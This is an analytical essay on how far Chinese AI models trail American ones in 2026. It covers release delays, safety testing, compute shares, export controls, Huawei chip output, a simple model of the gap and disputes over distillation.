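scaling01 suspected in July that Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up mostly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models, out of uncertainty about the law. If Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had been out, scaling01 argued, nobody would have talked about catching up, because these were "entirely different beasts". Both were out by September, and the prediction was about half right. On the ECI they scored well above K3, but Fable 5.1 was only four points better than Fable 5, which K3 had already faced.

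Public comparisons may become less reliable in the coming months. In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its filters against misuse (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. The six-week delay in Johnson's headline is separate and applies to training (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

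During a pause in releases, Anthropic's best public score doesn't change, so a better Chinese model immediately narrows the score gap. At the recent American rate of nearly three ECI points a month, a two-month pause could hide about six points of progress. The pause won't affect the backward-looking lag until a Chinese model matches Claude Fable 5.2. After that, a better Chinese model would appear to lead Anthropic, even if Anthropic's staff were already using a stronger model. OpenAI or Google could preserve the American lead in public comparisons by releasing something better.

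In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. A chief executive has obvious reasons to say this, but the Mythos dates support it.

### Safety testing and scores that are low on purpose

scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing by American laboratories could add another month to China's real lag. The direction is plausible, but the size is only a guess. Anthropic had government organizations and other outside groups test Mythos Preview for dangers that included cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Before releasing Fable 5, it also ran a program that rewarded outsiders for getting around the filters, and they spent over 1,000 hours trying. None of the 35 results that Moonshot published for Kimi K3 covered hacking, biology or chemistry. Moonshot may have tested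 for these dangers without publishing the results, though.

Moonshot was much more open about Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier describes its launch post as a "frank account" of how the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. Removing cyberattack material from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

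Moonshot's policy made K3.1 Pro fail twice as often as it would have otherwise. Anyone who reads the 81% as the limit of what Moonshot could build will overestimate China's lag in hacking.

American scores can also be low on purpose, but in a different way. Anthropic's filters are separate systems that block or redirect requests, so the underlying model keeps its abilities, and chosen customers can use them through Mythos 5. Testing Fable 5 on hacking therefore shows very little about Anthropic's capabilities. The same test fairly measures K3.1 Pro itself, but not what Moonshot is capable of.

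### What Chinese developers may be holding back

Moonshot presumably had a version of K3.1 Pro that scored the 90.5% but hasn't released it. This is a small example of a Chinese developer holding back a model more capable than the one it sells.

Chinese developers could easily have larger models that they haven't released. DeepSeek's newest release is V4.1 Flash, probably a light version, so its staff may already be using a bigger V4.1. China's chip shortage makes this more likely, because running a very large model for a few hundred researchers takes far less hardware than running it for millions of customers. But Chinese companies have a strong reason to release quickly, since new models lose their rank fast.

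Some Chinese developers have also stopped publishing the weights of their best models, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. This is a smaller problem for measuring the lag than keeping a model secret. Artificial Analysis could already test K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's paid service in October, when Maier wrote that nobody outside Moonshot could check the model's results until the weights came out. The weights matter more for other questions, such as how easily someone could retrain K3.1 Pro to recover the hacking skills that Moonshot removed.

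Developers probably held models back longer in the United States than in China in 2026, because Anthropic's 105 days would be hard to match. But Anthropic chose to publish its dates, and a Chinese company that held a model back for four months without disclosing it would leave no such record.

### What outsiders can infer, and what disclosure would help

A released model shows the minimum capability its developer had reached by the release date. The developer may now have a more capable model that it has not released.

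Even so, one known holding time is enough to put a rough upper limit on the internal lag. The lag would be longest if Moonshot's staff had no access to K3.1 Pro before its launch. On the Progress Index, China therefore reached Mythos Preview's level at most about 7.9 months after Anthropic's staff did, assuming again that Fable 5 is a fair stand-in. If Moonshot's staff had K3.1 Pro for a month before the launch, the internal lag was 6.9 months. It would equal the public lag of 4.5 months only if they had the model for 105 days.

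How much this uncertainty matters depends on the policy. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making advanced AI safe would take a slowdown of many years and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". An error of three and a half months makes no difference to that argument, but it matters a lot for Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one, because the error is longer than the wait.

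The most useful disclosure would be short, giving only the date when a company's staff first had wide use of a model and the model's score on a common set of tests with the filters off. Amodei's proposed law would produce some of the records needed. It would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has already let in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to Johnson. But in the passages Lifland quotes, companies would have to tell the public only about serious incidents, so the dates and scores could remain private.

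An American law would also reveal only how long American developers hold models before releasing them. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but an incident report needn't include how capable the model was or how long its developer had been using it.

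## Why the lag persists and why it stays short

Chinese models trail American ones on every broad ranking, but most estimates made in 2026 put the lag well under a year. China has far less money and computing power for AI than the United States. That shortage is a good explanation for why China is behind, but it seems large enough to cause a lag of years rather than months.

### How much computing power China has

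Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These figures date from October 2026 and include Chinese-made chips. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters and China 15%.

China's share may not have fallen, because the two estimates count different things. The older one adds up known computing clusters, while the newer one relies on customs records and production figures. The cluster data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's total, according to *US vs China*, a website that compares the two countries. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers in those data as lower bounds because little about China's computing infrastructure is public.

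A rough check gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), or a third of the country's AI computing power. China's total would then be about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 12% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide.

These shares don't count the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as China's, so they understate what Chinese developers can use. But the gaps between individual companies are also very large. In one recent year, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

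### What the training runs of 2025 show

Chinese developers do surprisingly well with so little compute. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for six models from 2025, with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 139 |
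| Grok 4 | United States | July | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | China | July | 4.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 140 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 145 |

GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored five points higher. Grok 4 used about 120 times as much as K2 Thinking and scored two points higher, which is within the margin of error. The compute estimates for both American models are speculative, but even if Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 were three times too high, GPT-5 would still have used about five times as much as K2 Thinking.

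This is partly because everyone's methods improved. K2 Thinking came out less than ten months after DeepSeek-R1, used about the same compute, and scored six points higher. In 2023, GPT-4 had used five times as much compute as either model and scored only 126. K2 Thinking also came out three months after GPT-5, so Moonshot had more time to learn.

Chinese developers seem at least as good as American ones at getting results from a small training run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, used about as much training compute as Qwen3 Thinking and scored five points lower. This isn't a fair test of OpenAI's skill, because the company designed gpt-oss to be cheap to run and kept its best work for GPT-5.

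The figures also suggest diminishing returns to compute. If compute were the only difference between K2 Thinking and GPT-5, each tenfold increase would add about four points, so the second four points would take ten times as much extra compute as the first. At the same rate, Grok 4 should have scored about 154, seven points more than it did. Returns may fall even faster at that size, xAI may have used its compute badly, or the estimate may be wrong. Comparing three companies that also differ in their data, methods and staff isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

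So a developer with a tenth of the compute can end up only slightly behind. But these figures cover only the training of the final model. A compute shortage probably hurts the earlier experiments more, especially if serving customers uses up most of the chips, as Lin Junyang said it did at Alibaba.

### Export controls and Huawei's chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries, and Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3, according to a report in The Information summarized in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026).

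A new Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November 2026 to stop this. Suppliers of American chips to a data center abroad now need an export license if the center offers companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, Cornelißen reports.

That limit is quite low. Running at a third of their top speed, 750 H100s do about 2.5 × 10^17 operations a second. They could train Kimi K2 Thinking in about six months, but training GPT-5 would take more than eight years.

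Chinese chips can't fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output should provide as much computing power as about 880,000 H100s, just under 4% of Nvidia's total of about 23 million.

Huawei's main problem is memory. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data, and export controls keep most of the foreign supply out of China. In 2028, Epoch expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of this memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei's output on Chinese memory alone would then be

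1 / (11 × 9) ≈ 1%

of Nvidia's. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes would raise that only to 11%.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that Huawei would make less than half of Nvidia's output in 2027 even if it increased production a hundredfold. This seems to be wrong. On Epoch's figures, a thirteenfold increase would be enough to reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output. Nvidia's output is growing, but not nearly fast enough to explain the gap between the two estimates.

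A country can be very short of chips and still have enough for one big training run. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has chips equal to about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee. But if the whole center ran at a third of its top speed for three months, it would do

81,000 × 10^15 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) × 1/3 ≈ 2 × 10^26 FLOP,

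about three times as much as GPT-5 took. One developer would need the entire site, which is where Gwern's worry about scattered chips comes in, and the software would have to work. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and badly documented. It expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

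### Money

American companies also have far more money. By Stanford HAI's count, which *US vs China* repeats, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, a ratio of 23 to 1. (The smaller American figure of $109 billion is for 2024.)

The Chinese total leaves out state funds and what Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance spend on AI from their own revenue. The US total also leaves out what Google, Meta and Amazon spend this way, which is much more.

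Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan a combined capital spend of up to $740 billion in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. A Chinese total is harder to give, partly because ByteDance is private and doesn't publish full accounts. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. If four Chinese companies each spent that much in 2026, their total would be about a tenth of the American one. The American total includes some spending on things other than AI, though AI accounts for most of its growth.

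The ratio for sales is similar. Epoch AI found in October that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. So the real difference in money is probably closer to ten to one than to 23 to one. Even with a difference that large, a lag of a few months seems remarkably short.

### Why following costs less than leading

A leading laboratory has to find out which ideas work. Suppose it tests ten ideas at $10 million each, one succeeds, and training the final model costs another $50 million, for a total of $150 million. A follower who already knows which idea works can skip the other nine tests and spend $60 million.

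Followers learn this partly from published papers and open-weight models. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough. OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret, but anyone could see that it worked and how well it scored, and DeepSeek soon followed with R1. Ideas also move from China to the United States. MTS Live's *America First* points out that several techniques from Chinese laboratories have become central to the design of American models.

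The invented countries Arden and Belmar can show why a lag like this might neither close nor grow. Arden's best model gains g points a month. Belmar would gain h points a month by its own efforts, and it also closes a fraction c of the remaining gap each month by copying. The gap stops changing when both countries gain the same number of points:

h + c × gap = g

gap = (g − h) / c

Suppose g is 3, which is roughly the recent American rate on the ECI, h is 2, and c is one eighth. The gap then settles at eight points, or a little under three months. Belmar never catches up because it makes slower progress on its own and has less to copy as the gap narrows, but it never falls far behind because a wider gap gives it more to copy.

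The values of h and c are guesses that give a gap of about the present size, but the model shows how different policies would change the gap. Taking away Belmar's chips lowers h, and preventing it from copying lowers c. Halving either would eventually double the gap to 16 points, or over five months. Halving both would widen it to 32 points, or nearly 11 months.

Slowing Arden down would have the opposite effect. At 2.5 points a month, its lead would shrink to four points. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask a similar question about what the gap would be if American companies deliberately slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips and copied outputs. The United States would lose less of its lead in a slowdown if more of China's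 progress came from copying, because China would have less new American work to copy.

### Distillation

Distillation is the most controversial kind of copying. A stronger "teacher" model answers questions or shows how to do a task, and developers train a "student" model on the results. In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

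AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review found that distillation had spread in China from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use, with the government's encouragement. Distillation appeals to teams because they pay once for a difficult answer and can then reuse it in training. Distillation isn't illegal, and developers elsewhere use it too, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

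American companies and officials say Chinese developers distill American models on an enormous scale. In July 2026, Anthropic said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation and called for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed.

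Chinese officials replied in July that distillation is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. By September, China was warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). Two people who know how Chinese developers work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

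Both sides have reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic wants protection from cheaper competitors, and Chinese companies want credit for their own work. Distillation can't reproduce everything the teacher model can do or remove the need for computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

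A student model mostly learns the skills covered by the prompts its developers sent to the teacher model. This may be one reason, along with tuning to public tests, that Chinese models do better on familiar tests than on new, private ones.

The effects of OpenAI's and Anthropic's new safeguards against distillation are the best evidence of how much it matters. Z.ai did not release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November as planned, partly because the safeguards were working, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

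A company would hardly look for new models to distill if distillation contributed little. But if Moonshot can switch to Google's and Meta's best models, which are also close to the frontier, safeguards at two other companies remove only part of the benefit. Distillation probably shortens China's lag noticeably without being the main reason it is short. It does little to explain why Kimi K3 beat every American model on some tests, because a model that only imitated others would have trouble surpassing all of them.

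### Whether the lag could grow to nine months

In late November 2026, Ahmed reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and the distillation crackdown. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* was about as pessimistic.

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. According to The Business Times, it expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027. Faisal adds that Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and that Nvidia has asked its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Moonshot is trying to rent more chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, but a person familiar with its operations said the capacity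 available inside China could not make up the shortfall.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model on the Progress Index, matches Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026. If no Chinese company releases a better model, the lag on that index will reach nine months on 1 June 2027. If Z.ai releases GLM-5.5 at the end of March and it beats K3.1 Pro, the lag will peak at seven months and then fall.

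So a nine-month lag is possible only if every Chinese developer stalls until June, which seems unlikely. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro three months after K3, so it doesn't always wait for a new flagship to improve its models. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, using an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. This is Z.ai's claim about its own product, but a company short of chips has good reason to look for such improvements. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max may already be better than K3.1 Pro.

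The Arden and Belmar model also suggests a slower change. If the two crackdowns halved both h and c in December 2026, the gap would grow from eight points to about 17 by July 2027, equivalent to a lag of between five and six months. The lag would not pass nine months until much later.

The answer also depends on the test. In May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months on the ECI since 2023. A nine-month lag would be only slightly longer than these, but it would be three times the lag on the Progress Index in early December.

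All the reports of delays rely on anonymous sources. Moonshot expects a 12-month delay if it loses all its overseas access, which hasn't happened. The rule requires licenses for large amounts of computing power but doesn't forbid smaller amounts.

### Whether export controls speed up Chinese chips

Many critics think the controls will backfire. According to *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, the controls have given Huawei and other Chinese companies a strong incentive to develop their own technology. If China learned to make advanced chips while the United States still depended on factories in Taiwan, a blockade or a war would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI.

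There are some signs of this. Chinese chips now run popular models and have begun to train new ones, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. In theory, a cluster of that size would be more than enough for a model that large. Huawei's chip production should also nearly double in 2026, from 800,000 to 1.5 million.

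But the incentive doesn't remove the obstacles. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's leading chip of 2025 used processors from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea, and it expects the stockpile of such parts to run out in 2026. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area, because it can't buy the most advanced manufacturing machines. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

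Epoch AI estimates that disruptions to the supply of semiconductors today would hurt China 2.7 times as much as they would hurt the United States.

The controls have probably made Chinese companies buy more Chinese chips than they otherwise would have, and that money pays for better ones. But the Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls don't explain all of Huawei's growth. The critics may be right about the 2030s, but in 2027 the chips that Chinese developers lose to the controls will almost certainly outweigh the extra ones that Huawei makes.

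Rhodium Group describes a different effect that is already visible. Because the controls limit China's computing power, Chinese companies have concentrated on cheap open-weight models that are nearly as good as the best, and the government aims to have AI agents, applications and devices across 70% of the economy by 2027. A lag of a few months matters much less to that plan than it would in a race to build the best model.

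### What each side predicts for 2027

In June 2026, Z.ai expected to have a model in the class of Anthropic's Claude Mythos within six to nine months, or by March 2027 at the latest, according to LatestLY's *Beijing-Based Z.ai Launches GLM 5.2 Open-Weight Model* (2026). Its GLM-5.3 has since matched some of Mythos Preview's hacking skills, but the flagship most likely to match the rest is late, and one source now expects it in the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai could still meet its forecast, but with very little time to spare.

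Those who expect the gap to widen point to the same months. If they are right, GLM-5.5 will arrive in late spring or be no better than K3.1 Pro, and Kimi K4 will appear around July, by which time American companies may have released one or two more generations of models.

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), Lennart Heim, then at the research organization RAND, combined the two views. He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year while the United States kept its large lead in computing power. He was wrong about the date, since China was still over seven months behind on the ECI in December 2025. But his main point was that a country with more chips can run far more copies of an equally good model, and that would still be true in 2027 even if the lag disappeared.

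China's share of computing power may not change much by 2031. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at about 11% now and assumes it will be about 15% then. The 15% figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch's forecast for Huawei unless China keeps getting a lot of foreign chips, bought or smuggled.

American policy could change this quickly, in either direction. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so Huawei would need more than three years at its 2026 rate to produce the same computing power.
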